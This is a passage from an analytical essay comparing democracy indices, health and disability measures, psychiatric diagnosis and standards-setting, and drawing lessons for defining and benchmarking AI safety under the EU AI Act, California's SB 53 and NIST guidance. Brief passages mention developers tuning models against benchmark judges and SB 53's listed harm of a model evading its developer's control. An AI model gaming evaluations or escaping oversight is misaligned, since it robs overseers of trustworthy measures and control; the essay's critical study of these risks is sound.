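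Coppedge and colleagues correct for this with item response theory, the method that Stewart and colleagues applied to refusals. The statistical model treats each rating as an imperfect sign of the true level of violence, and estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is. This only works if the experts have rated some of the same things, so several hundred of them rate more than one country. Many also rate vignettes, short descriptions of invented cases. Suppose Ana gives her country a 3 and Ben gives his a 2. If Ben also rates most vignettes one step lower than Ana does, the model will put the two countries close together. The published score has a margin of uncertainty, which is wider when experts disagree or few of them answered.

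Benchmark builders could copy this. If one panel rates a British chatbot's replies and another rates an Indian chatbot's, both could also rate the same 20 invented replies to show whether one panel is stricter.

This method has a drawback when the concept is in dispute. V-Dem's model assumes that the experts are all judging the same thing, and it gives less weight to those whose ratings consistently differ from everyone else's. Suppose four people rate a chatbot's replies for safety and only one of them counts prejudice as a safety problem. The model could treat her as unreliable even though she is consistently applying a different conception of safety. V-Dem reduces this risk by asking experts narrow questions, such as how much violence there was, and using formulas to calculate how democratic a country is. AI evaluators should do the same.

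V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret partly to protect them from repressive governments and partly because its ratings can affect a country's standing, which gives some governments a reason to try to influence the ratings. A developer with access to a benchmark's judge model can test thousands of versions of a chatbot's reply during training to find which one the judge rates most highly, whereas a government can't rerun an election to see which version the experts prefer.

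### Polity and Freedom House

The American organisation Freedom House (2026) scores each country on 25 questions, ten on political rights and 15 on civil liberties, each worth up to four points. It bases its standards largely on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and applies them to every country. Analysts propose scores and defend them at meetings with staff and outside advisers, who aim for a consensus. V-Dem's experts work alone, and their disagreements affect the published uncertainty. Li and colleagues found a similar difference between benchmark builders who try to remove disagreement and those who want to represent it.

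Freedom House starts from the previous year's score and normally changes it only if something has happened in the country. This keeps the series steady, but an old mistake could remain for a long time. V-Dem recalculates every year's scores with each new edition, so it can correct earlier mistakes, but a score quoted from an old report may no longer match the current one.

Polity, run by the Center for Systemic Peace, scores each country on a single scale from −10 to +10, based on how leaders gain power, what limits them and how open political competition is. The share of adults who can vote does not count toward the score, so a country could score well while barring women from voting.

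The United States is an example of how far these ratings can differ. Pew Research Center's *Democracy indicators show a decline in America’s standing in recent years* and its accompanying article provide the figures for Polity and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier score | Latest score given | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's liberal index | 0 to 1 | 0.79 (2023) | 0.57 (2025) | No longer a liberal democracy |
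| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 84 (2024) | 81 (2025) | Free |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | 0 to 10 | 8.05 (2015) | 7.65 (2025) | Flawed democracy |
| Polity | −10 to +10 | +10 (2015) | +5 (2020) | No longer a democracy |

All four ratings fell, but V-Dem's fell much further than Freedom House's. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest decline was in the legislature's power to restrain the president, which fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year. Such restraints are a large part of V-Dem's liberal index, whereas Freedom House spreads its points over many other rights. V-Dem's score might have fallen further, but its experts reassess elections only in election years, so the 2025 figure still reflects the quality of the 2024 election.

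The four status labels look more contradictory than the scores because each organisation sets its own cutoffs. Readers should be equally careful when comparing "High" or "Critical" ratings in two AI companies' system cards, since the companies may also use different cutoffs.

A global average of democracy also depends on how countries are weighted. Nord and colleagues find that liberal democracy is back to its 1995 level if every country counts equally, its 1978 level if countries are weighted by population, and its 1989 level if they are weighted by land area. It is at its lowest for more than 50 years if they are weighted by the size of their economies. An average safety score for AI models would similarly depend on whether each model counts equally or in proportion to its users.

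Even when ratings agree, their publishers may describe them differently. Food Logistics' *U.S. Democracy Deteriorates Following President Trump's Inauguration* reports that almost 75% of countries improved or stayed the same in the Economist Group's 2025 index, which the company took as a sign that the global decline might be over. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) announced a 20th consecutive year of decline because 54 countries got worse and only 35 improved. But Freedom House covers 195 countries, so by its count about 72% improved or stayed the same.

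### When similar indices give different answers

In 2002 Munck and Verkuilen divided building a democracy index into three tasks. Conceptualization means deciding which attributes belong to democracy and how they fit together. Measurement means choosing what to observe for each attribute and how to score it. Aggregation means combining the scores, or deciding not to. They examined the indices researchers used most and concluded that none handled all three tasks well.

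A mistake in the first task can make an index useless for some research, however accurate its data are. If an index counts economic equality as part of democracy, researchers can't use it to test whether democracy makes countries more equal, because a country's score already depends partly on how equal it is. A safety index that gives marks for medical knowledge would have the same problem in testing whether more capable models are safer.

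Democracy indices agree closely, which often reassures the people who use them and can make the choice of index seem unimportant. V-Dem's electoral index correlates at 0.90 with Freedom House's political rights ratings and at 0.85 with Polity, and *Relationships between democracy measures* gives a median correlation of 0.87 among graded measures.

*Correlation Versus Interchangeability* (Casper and Tufis, 2003) tested whether the choice of democracy measure affects research findings. It applied an existing model of democratization to more than 120 countries between 1951 and 1992, then repeated the test with different democracy measures. Some findings stayed the same, but most did not.

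This is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose indices A and B correlate at 0.9, and B correlates at 0.3 with economic growth. The correlation between A and growth must then lie within

0.9 × 0.3 ± √((1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.3²))

which is anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.69. A researcher using A could find a strong link between democracy and growth, or a weak link in the opposite direction. Two indices can also correlate strongly because they agree about Norway and North Korea, while disagreeing about the countries in between, where most of the interesting changes happen.

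An AI company that replaces a slow safety benchmark with a quick one should therefore not rely only on a correlation of 0.9 between them, because using the quick one might lead to a different conclusion about which training method makes models safer. Democracy researchers can repeat an old study with another index, because V-Dem's data for most countries begin in 1900 or earlier. AI researchers may not be able to repeat a study this way, since a company can withdraw a model before anyone has tried another benchmark on it. They need to run several benchmarks while the model is still available.

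### Whether democracy has declined

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) questioned whether the world was becoming less democratic. They pointed out that most evidence of a decline came from experts' judgements. They looked instead at facts that require less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade.

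Little and Meng considered two explanations. Experts might have become gloomier after reading so much about democracy in crisis, and given lower ratings to countries that had hardly changed. Or leaders might have switched to subtler methods that don't show up in the facts Little and Meng counted. If a president's friends bought most of the country's television stations and he won the next election by the same margin as the last, the election results wouldn't show a decline, but an expert on the media would probably give the country a lower score. Little and Meng conceded that the world might be getting less democratic only in ways that require judgement to detect, but they thought the existing evidence didn't justify saying so.

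V-Dem researchers replied that they had tested for a "bad-vibes bias" among their experts and found no evidence of it. They also argued that "objective" indicators contain hidden judgements. For example, someone has to decide whether the government could have lost an election held while the main opposition leader was in prison. Freedom House's researchers said that they cover a wider range of rights and freedoms than Little and Meng did.

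Part of the dispute is about what democracy is. *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* describes Little and Meng's conception as "quasi-minimalist", because it centres on elections that can remove a government, though they also considered limits on the executive and freedom of the media. People who think democracy is mainly about elections will find Little and Meng's evidence more reassuring than people who think it also requires a lively press. But whether experts have become gloomier is a factual question, which researchers can investigate whatever they think democracy is.

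*Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, checks the experts' scores against observable facts. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed V-Dem's experts to study their pessimism, and Little and Meng commented on the research design. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their answer to critics, Little and Meng said they had wanted to provoke a debate about how to study the question better. This is close to the productive rivalry Gallie hoped for, and it happened because both sides could examine the same published data.

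AI evaluators could also compare judgements with simple counts, such as how many harmful replies users reported. If a judge model's scores got worse while reported harm stayed the same, evaluators would know to check whether the judge had changed. But the counts might miss some harms. A chatbot trained to avoid obviously dangerous sentences might still encourage a user to stop seeing a doctor, much as a leader can learn to control the press without stealing an election. A developer can also retrain a model to do better on the counts in a few weeks, long before a debate like the one over democracy could settle which measure to believe.

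### Three accounts of health

The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), in force since 1948, defines health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being", and adds that being free of disease isn't enough. This definition encouraged governments to think about poverty and loneliness as well as infections. But hardly anyone has complete well-being, so taken literally, the definition makes almost everyone unhealthy almost all the time.

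In the 1970s the philosopher Christopher Boorse tried to define health without relying on values. In his account, the function of an organ is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction. People have a disease if some part of their body or mind performs its function less well than is statistically typical for their species, sex and age. A 70-year-old who hears less well than a 20-year-old is therefore not diseased if other 70-year-olds hear about as badly. Whether anybody minds the condition is irrelevant, so cowpox is a disease even for someone who is glad to have caught it because it protects against smallpox.

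Boorse accepted that the line between typical and low functioning is a matter of convention. Elselijn Kingma's deeper objection is that the choice of comparison group also needs justification. A damaged liver is typical among heavy drinkers, so someone who compares people only by age and sex has already decided that heavy drinkers should not be their own comparison group.

Machteld Huber and colleagues proposed in 2011 that health is the ability to adapt and manage one's own life when facing physical, emotional and social challenges. They thought the WHO definition suited an age of infectious disease better than one in which many people live for decades with a chronic illness. Their definition has a drawback too, because people with more money and help usually find it easier to manage and so would count as healthier.

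These accounts can lead to opposite judgements about the same people. Rosa is 68, controls her diabetes with insulin and runs a choir. Daniel is 30 and has no disease, but since losing his job he has stopped opening his post and can't organise his days. On Boorse's account, Rosa has a disease and Daniel doesn't, but on Huber and colleagues' account she may be healthier than he is. Neither has complete well-being. A survey that counts diagnoses and one that measures how people cope could both be accurate and still produce different results about which town is healthier.

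Someone might define safe AI as Boorse defined health, so that a model is safe if it causes no more harm than is typical for models of its kind. AILuminate's grades, which compare models with a reference group, already work roughly like this. But the typical chatbot may change within months, while the typical human heart changes very little over a century. A model could stop counting as safe because its competitors improved, or still count as safe because they were all equally bad.

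### Disability weights

Health officials can't wait for agreement about Rosa and Daniel before deciding what to spend money on. The Global Burden of Disease study, a long-running project to compare the damage done by different diseases, helps them by combining early death and illness into one unit, the disability-adjusted life year:

Total burden = years lost to early death + (people affected × years × disability weight)

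The Global Burden of Disease study gives each health condition a disability weight from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state as bad as death. Blindness had a weight of about 0.6 when the study began in the 1990s and 0.195 in the 2010 edition.

| Programme | Years saved if the weight is 0.6 | Years saved if the weight is 0.195 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent 1,000 people from being blind for ten years | 6,000 | 1,950 |
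| Prevent 100 deaths that would each occur 30 years early | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The old weight favours preventing blindness, and the new one favours preventing the deaths, although blindness itself hasn't changed.

In the 1990s the researchers asked panels of health professionals to trade off benefits to people with different conditions. For the 2010 edition they instead gave more than 30,000 people brief descriptions of two individuals and asked which one was healthier. They also stated that the weights measure loss of health, not loss of well-being. A blind person may face many obstacles and still seem quite healthy, so one would expect blindness to get a lower weight.

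The answers were surprisingly consistent. The researchers ran surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, as well as online, and each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or more with the combined results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. But the answers depended heavily on wording. After the researchers revised some descriptions for the 2013 edition, the weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215. Most respondents had never been deaf or blind, and they had only a sentence or two describing each condition.

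An AI evaluator could use the same method to estimate how bad different harms are. Respondents might read about one person who lost a month's wages to a scam and another who spent a week in hospital after getting bad advice, then say who suffered the greater harm. This would replace one engineer's guess with the opinions of thousands of people, and show how much those opinions vary. It wouldn't settle the argument between Maya and Tom, because the average answer wouldn't prove either of them wrong. The method also works better for common harms than for catastrophes, which are hard to imagine or describe in two sentences.

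The weights that a health measure gives to deafness and blindness don't affect which of them a virus causes. But an AI developer who knows a safety benchmark's weights can work on the failures that lose the most points and ignore the rest, including new kinds of harm that have no weight yet.

### The 2000 ranking of health systems

In its *World Health Report 2000*, the WHO ranked the health systems of 191 countries. France came first and the United States 37th. The WHO gave each country a score for five goals:

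| Goal | Weight |
|---|---|
| The population's overall level of health | 25% |
| Equality in health | 25% |
| Responsiveness to people's expectations, such as prompt and respectful treatment | 12.5% |
| Equality in responsiveness | 12.5% |
| Fairness in how people pay for care | 25% |

The weights came from a survey of about 1,000 people, roughly half of whom worked for the WHO. A worse problem was that many of the figures being weighted were estimated from other countries' data. Philip Musgrove, the report's editor-in-chief, later wrote that 61% of the figures behind the ranking were imputed in this way. For the United States, the WHO had real data only on life expectancy and child survival, which accounted for half of the score. Musgrove called the country's famous 37th place a "zombie number" that should have disappeared long ago.

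Many people also misread what the ranking measured. The United States came 15th on the five goals. It fell to 37th in the main ranking because that ranking compared each country's results with what the WHO thought it could have achieved given its spending and level of education. A poor country that did well with little money could therefore rank above a rich country with healthier people. This is a reasonable way to judge a health ministry, but patients can't use it to find the best care.

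The ranking did draw attention to unfair payment and disrespectful treatment, which governments had often neglected. The WHO could have drawn the same attention by publishing the scores for the five goals separately and leaving blanks where it had no data. It has not repeated the overall ranking.

Anyone who ranks AI companies will also have missing data, since companies choose which test results to publish. Filling a gap with the average for similar models would be even less reliable than it was for countries. Most countries lacked data on responsiveness because nobody had collected any, whereas an AI company may have run a test and withheld a bad result. An average score would then reward the company for withholding it. An evaluator should show the gap and, if possible, run the test independently.

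### Psychiatric diagnosis after 1980

Before 1980, psychiatrists often disagreed about a patient's diagnosis. When researchers showed American and British psychiatrists the same filmed interviews, the Americans diagnosed schizophrenia much more readily. The American Psychiatric Association tried to fix this in the third edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM, published in 1980. Robert Spitzer and his colleagues replaced loose descriptions with explicit criteria, mostly without adopting a theory of what caused each disorder.

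Since 1987 the manual has required at least five of nine symptoms within the same two weeks to diagnose an episode of major depression. At least one must be low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The others include poor sleep, tiredness and thoughts of death. A clinician can apply this rule without knowing what depression is. But it allows 227 different combinations of symptoms, and two patients with the same diagnosis may share only one of them. Even patients who share a symptom may experience opposite changes, since the manual counts sleeping too much and too little as the same symptom, and does the same for eating.

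Clear diagnostic criteria didn't guarantee that clinicians would agree. Before the psychiatric manual DSM-5 came out in 2013, pairs of clinicians tested its criteria by separately interviewing the same patients. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression. This is probably partly because clinicians still have to judge how severe a symptom is, and patients may describe themselves differently in a second interview.

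Perfect agreement among clinicians on diagnoses would not have shown that the categories in the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) were valid. Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, said in 2013 that the manual was reliable but weak on validity, because it grouped patients by symptoms rather than by any objective measure. He announced that the institute would move its research away from the manual's categories.

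The criteria couldn't settle when grief should be diagnosed as depression. Until 2013 the manual generally told clinicians not to diagnose major depression in people who had recently lost a loved one, unless their symptoms were unusually severe or long-lasting. The fifth edition removed this exception. Some psychiatrists welcomed the change because bereaved people can be seriously depressed and need treatment. Others thought it turned normal sadness into an illness. Clinicians could have applied either rule consistently, so consistency was no reason to prefer one over the other.

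Written criteria are still worth having. Before the diagnostic manual adopted them in 1980, it was hard to tell whether two psychiatrists disagreed about the patient or about the meaning of "schizophrenia". Afterwards, critics could argue that a particular line in the manual was wrong. A benchmark for harmful advice would benefit in the same way from a written rule about when a reply must suggest urgent help. Its builders should report how often raters agree, but they shouldn't present this as proof that the rule captures what is harmful. They should also date each version of the rule, so that nobody mistakes a change in the criteria for a change in the models.

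Psychiatrists had years to find the faults in each edition of the DSM, and their patients weren't trying to pass a test. People with depression can't get rid of their symptoms by reading the list of nine, but a developer can train a chatbot on a published rule until it adds "please seek urgent help" to every reply, even to people with a mild cold. The benchmark's builders would then need a second rule against needless alarm, and probably a third once developers had trained for the second. They can make this kind of training harder by keeping the test messages secret, while still publishing the criteria so that doctors and patients can criticise them.

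## What standards bodies can settle

The psychiatrists who wrote the DSM gave clinicians a common rule for diagnosing depression without agreeing on what depression is. Standards bodies do similar work for industry. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two federations of national bodies, publish documents that give manufacturers, testers and buyers the same terms, methods or requirements. CEN and CENELEC do this for Europe.

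Standards are usually voluntary, but a law can give companies a reason to follow them. The EU's AI Act sets fairly general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and the European Commission has requested standards to fill in the details. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a system that conforms to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission first checks whether each standard reflects the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. A standards committee's wording can therefore determine, in practice, what the law requires.

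### From proposal to vote

A standard begins with a proposal that sets its scope. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a handbook for standards writers better known as Guide 51, advises committees to ask at this stage who will apply the standard, whom it will affect and whether anyone will use it for testing. Experts then write a draft, and committee members comment on it until they reach consensus. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement and the "absence of sustained opposition" from any important group on a major point, so it doesn't require unanimity.

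National bodies then collect public comments and vote. An international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A guide such as Guide 51 needs 75% of the votes cast. A definition can therefore become official even if up to a quarter of the voters reject it. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years.

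Europe's AI standards show how long standardisation can take. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published standards from the European AI committee and 35 in development. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management, which covers how a company organises, controls and documents its work. The standard does not specify how safe the company's product has to be.

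The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is closer to that question but is still a draft. The Lithuanian Standards Board's *AI risk management* (2026) lists a public comment period of 15 May to 14 July 2026. *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, gives 11 November as the deadline for Germans to comment on a bilingual version.

CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the procedure. Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a standard went well, there would be no final vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus. Their worry is especially serious for a disputed term, because a critic's objection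 might change the wording only after companies have built products around it.

### Freedom from intolerable risk

Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk again combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm covers injury, ill health, and damage to property or the environment. A risk is tolerable if it is "accepted in a given context" based on "the current values of society".

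Applying that last phrase requires most of the judgement. A society doesn't have one set of values, and the guide contains no method for identifying the values it does have. It lists other factors that can help determine tolerable risk, including cost and what engineers can achieve, but doesn't assign them weights. In a standard on electrical energy storage, the IEC notes that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case". Fearnley and Habli likewise find no universal level of acceptable risk in safety engineering, because the criteria vary by industry and application.

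IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, shows how engineers work with such a definition. It defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". Suppose that the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously about once in ten years, and an automatic system should then open a valve. If the regulator will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years, the highest acceptable probability that the system fails when the pressure rises is

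(1/5,000) ÷ (1/10) = 0.002

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, each with its own range of failure probabilities. A value of 0.002 falls in level 2, which runs from 0.001 to 0.01. If the regulator will tolerate only one explosion in 50,000 years, the value falls to 0.0002, and the system has to meet the stricter level 3. People who disagree about how many explosions are tolerable can still agree on what follows from each number.

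ISO and IEC also advise authors to avoid using "safe" and "safety" as descriptions wherever they can, because the public tends to take "safe" as a promise of protection from every hazard. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", and "slip resistant" to "safe" for a floor covering. ISO and IEC, which publish the best-known definition of safety, thus recommend naming the particular protection instead, much as Cappelen recommends for "democracy".

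### Definitions written for AI

ISO/IEC 22989, an AI vocabulary published in 2022, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". That definition leaves open whose expectations count, and a lender and a rejected applicant will expect different things from the same model. The general software-testing standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1, defines testing as activities that help with the "discovery and evaluation of properties of test items". Testers with any conception of safety can use this definition because it doesn't specify which properties matter.

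The European draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is more specific. It covers risks to "health, safety and fundamental rights", the three interests that the AI Act protects. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) notes that the draft also considers the needs of vulnerable people. The Act lists rights separately from safety, so legislators did not have to settle whether discrimination is a safety problem. A bank whose model turns down too many applicants from one ethnic group has to manage that risk either way.

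The draft also counts damage to property or the environment as harm only when it can affect people's health, safety or rights, whereas Guide 51 counts it as a harm in itself. The draft requires developers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, even when it is intentional. Lin and colleagues' narrower definition of safety might let developers treat predictable abuse as a security problem for someone else to handle.

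However, the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so each provider has to set its own objective criteria and judge its product against them. Setting these criteria is harder for rights than for injuries. A hospital can decide how many missed diagnoses it will accept, but many people would say that a company may not decide how much discrimination is acceptable. The draft's annex on setting criteria for rights is informative, which means it adds no requirements.

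The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postpones the rules on high-risk AI systems and gives the delay in preparing standards as one reason. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit assessment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, the date is 2 August 2028.

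The Omnibus also clarified "safety component", a term used in deciding which systems are high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. In a lift, software that stops the doors closing on someone would qualify, while software that only shortens waiting times would not, unless its failure would endanger people. The provider decides the intended purpose, but others can check whether a failure would endanger anyone.

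California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns a much narrower set of harms. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
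- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Ten deaths a year from a chatbot's poor advice would not meet this definition even after a century, because they would be separate incidents. The definition includes figures, but someone still has to judge whether a risk is "material" and whether the model contributed "materially". Large developers choose their own thresholds for assessing catastrophic risk and must publish them.

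Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Systemic risks include large-scale effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so the term is far broader than California's. Developers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. The Omnibus did not change the timetable for this duty. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect it since August 2026.

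The European standards that the Commission requested cover high-risk systems, so developers of general-purpose models mostly rely on a code of practice that the Commission has endorsed. The European Union notes that such codes have limited legal effect and don't give companies a presumption of conformity. The law therefore requires standardised tests, although no one has yet settled what most of them should be.

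### American guidance on benchmarks

NIST has concentrated on how to run and report tests. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft that aims to make tests of language models more valid, transparent and reproducible. The draft's practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. The comment also offers findings on the reliability of AI agents.

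People who think of safety mainly in terms of discrimination could take part too. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups praised the effort and asked NIST to expand it. They called NIST's centre the "Center for AI Safety and Innovation", but its real name is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

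NIST's AI 800-3 deals with uncertainty in benchmark scores. NIST demonstrated its statistical method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks that test knowledge or reasoning. The method could help an evaluator decide whether two safety scores really differ, but not whether the benchmark measures safety.

In August 2026 NIST released a draft framework for organisations that want to design their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with "one-size-fits-all tests". A hospital that follows the framework should get results that suit its patients better, but they will be harder to compare with another hospital's. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, asks for comments on a draft about one narrow quantity, uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without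 it. "SI", for super intelligence, is the agency's new term for AI.

National institutes have also agreed on some common practices. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, includes institutes in Britain, Japan, Kenya and the United States. Its guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves out the interpretation of results. That probably made agreement easier, since evaluators can run a test in the same way and still disagree about whether a 2% failure rate is safe.

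### Four ways to write the standard

Suppose a standards body has to write rules for chatbots that people in distress may use. It has at least four options.

| Option | What the standard might require |
|---|---|
| Define the outcome | The chatbot exposes users to no intolerable risk of harm |
| Standardize the process | The developer identifies hazards, sets criteria, runs tests and keeps records |
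| Define narrow terms | The developer reports how often the chatbot fails to suggest urgent help, using a fixed test |
| Fix a threshold | The failure rate on that test is at most 2%, and the committee reviews the figure after 12 months |

Defining the outcome gives everyone the same question to answer but does little to make the answers comparable. Two developers could both call their chatbots safe while making different assumptions about what is tolerable. The definition favors whoever interprets it later, which may be a court, a regulator or the company itself. A broad definition can also help users, because it covers harms that nobody on the committee thought of. SB 53 avoids some of the vagueness by using numerical thresholds, but it then excludes every harm that doesn't meet them.

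A process standard lets an auditor compare what developers did, such as whether they considered users with eating disorders and whether they recorded the failures they found. If developers also have to publish their criteria, customers can compare those. Large companies have an advantage because they can afford staff to keep the records, which is one reason the Omnibus lets smaller ones submit simplified documentation. But a developer can follow every step and still choose a lax criterion. One company might accept a failure rate of 1% and another 10%, and both would conform.

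Scores are comparable only if the standard uses a narrow term and fixes the prompts, the safeguards and the whole scoring protocol. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that changing the scorer can reorder models. Narrow terms also favour concerns that are easy to test. Omitting urgent help is much easier to count than making a lonely person more dependent over six months, so dependence may never get a term. Buyers may also treat a handful of good results as proof of safety in general, as they might with the grades from industry benchmarks. A committee can reduce both problems by defining terms for several conceptions of safety, as V-Dem does with its indices of democracy.

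A threshold lets buyers compare pass/fail results as well as scores, and it gives users a minimum to cite when a product falls short. Companies that already pass benefit most, and they have a reason to send experts to the committee that picks the number. Thresholds can also go out of date, because a developer may replace its model several times in the twelve months that even a quick standards committee needs. The number may also be a poor proxy for the risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while SB 53 starts at 10²⁶, so a model between the two is presumed to have high-impact capabilities under the AI Act but falls below SB 53's threshold.

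For general-purpose models, combining the third option with the second seems the best place to start. People who disagree about safety can use narrow results, and the records let them check how a developer got those results. Thresholds make more sense for a particular use, where someone is accountable to the people at risk. An outcome definition can still help a court address harms nobody foresaw, but it isn't enough for a benchmark.

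### How engineers chose tolerable risks

Older industries give some reason to think that people can agree on procedures without agreeing on values. Britain's Health and Safety Executive developed its approach for nuclear power in the 1980s and later applied it more widely. As a guide, the approach treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 as intolerable for workers and above one in 10,000 as intolerable for the public. Risks below about one in a million are broadly acceptable. Between these levels, employers must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Billarand (2022), a presentation on radiation protection, shows a similar scale, with a band of risk that is tolerable for workers but normally unacceptable for the public.

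A trade unionist may think workers deserve the same risk limit as everyone else, while a factory owner may think both limits are too strict. They can still agree that a machine kills about one worker in 20,000 a year and that a new guard would halve this. The procedure shows them where they disagree and lets the factory operate in the meantime, even though it doesn't reconcile their values.

Aviation shows how much these procedures can depend on accident records. When regulators wrote guidance on certifying airliners, they started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. The regulators assumed that a design might have about 100 possible failures that could cause a catastrophe, and divided the risk among them:

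10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The regulators started from the existing safety record and asked that new aircraft be no worse, so they did not have to decide how many deaths to accept in exchange for affordable air travel. On this basis, they allowed each such failure a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour.

This is good evidence that a procedure can work while people disagree about how much harm is tolerable. It is weaker evidence about disputes over what counts as harm, because everyone agreed that a plane crash was harmful, and it is less clear whether emotional dependence on a chatbot is.

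AI also lacks comparable records. Investigators can find a crashed aircraft, but a user who follows bad medical advice from an AI system may never tell anyone where the advice came from. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as future work. Even with a good list of incidents, calculating a rate would require a count of how often people had used the system in the same way.

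If each conversation has an independent probability p of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing no serious harm in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, an evaluator therefore needs about 3/p conversations with no serious harm, or three million for a rate of one in a million. A popular chatbot soon has that many conversations, but nobody learns what happened to most of its users afterwards.

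Benchmarks can supply a small part of what is missing. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm on one benchmark, and such requests made up about 0.05% of a sample of real conversations. This gives

(1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 = 0.000011

or about one unrefused request in 90,000. It is closer to the engineers' idea of risk than a refusal rate is, but it counts replies and not injuries, and some of those replies may have been helpful. Severity is missing too. Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguished between levels of it, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

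There are no accidents to count for the catastrophes that worry people most, and ISO/IEC warn that a small number of accidents "does not necessarily imply a low risk". Engineers in other fields can test parts of a system separately, such as the valve on the chemical tank, and calculate the risk of a rare disaster. Nobody can yet break a language model into parts with known failure rates, so a figure such as one in a billion would be a guess.

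### Why 2% and not 3%

When reasonable people disagree about how much risk is tolerable, a committee's choice of exactly 2% is partly arbitrary, as is a speed limit of 30 rather than 31. But people can have good reasons to rule out 90 outside a school without proving that 30 is right. Similarly, a committee can rule out a chatbot that misses half of all emergencies, and it can rule out a demand for perfection that would take every chatbot away from people who have no other help at night. Guide 51 encourages committees to consider keeping a short record of the reasons for their decisions, which lets critics challenge those reasons directly.

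The objection is much stronger when the people at risk had no say. A person preparing a report on European AI standards complained to the European Ombudsman after asking the Commission about transparency and the mix of experts on the committee. If most of the experts work for companies that will have to meet the limit, outsiders have reason to doubt that it was based on "the current values of society". A public comment period helps, but less so if the committee can defer the comments to the next edition.

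The history of ISO/IEC Guide 51 suggests that an official definition will not end the argument about safety, though some people fear or hope it will. The first edition defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", almost word for word the definition that Habli later adapted for AI. The 2014 edition uses different wording and, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC Guide 51:2014* (2014), has been under review since October 2024. The new EU definition of "safety component" took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original rules for many high-risk systems were due to apply.

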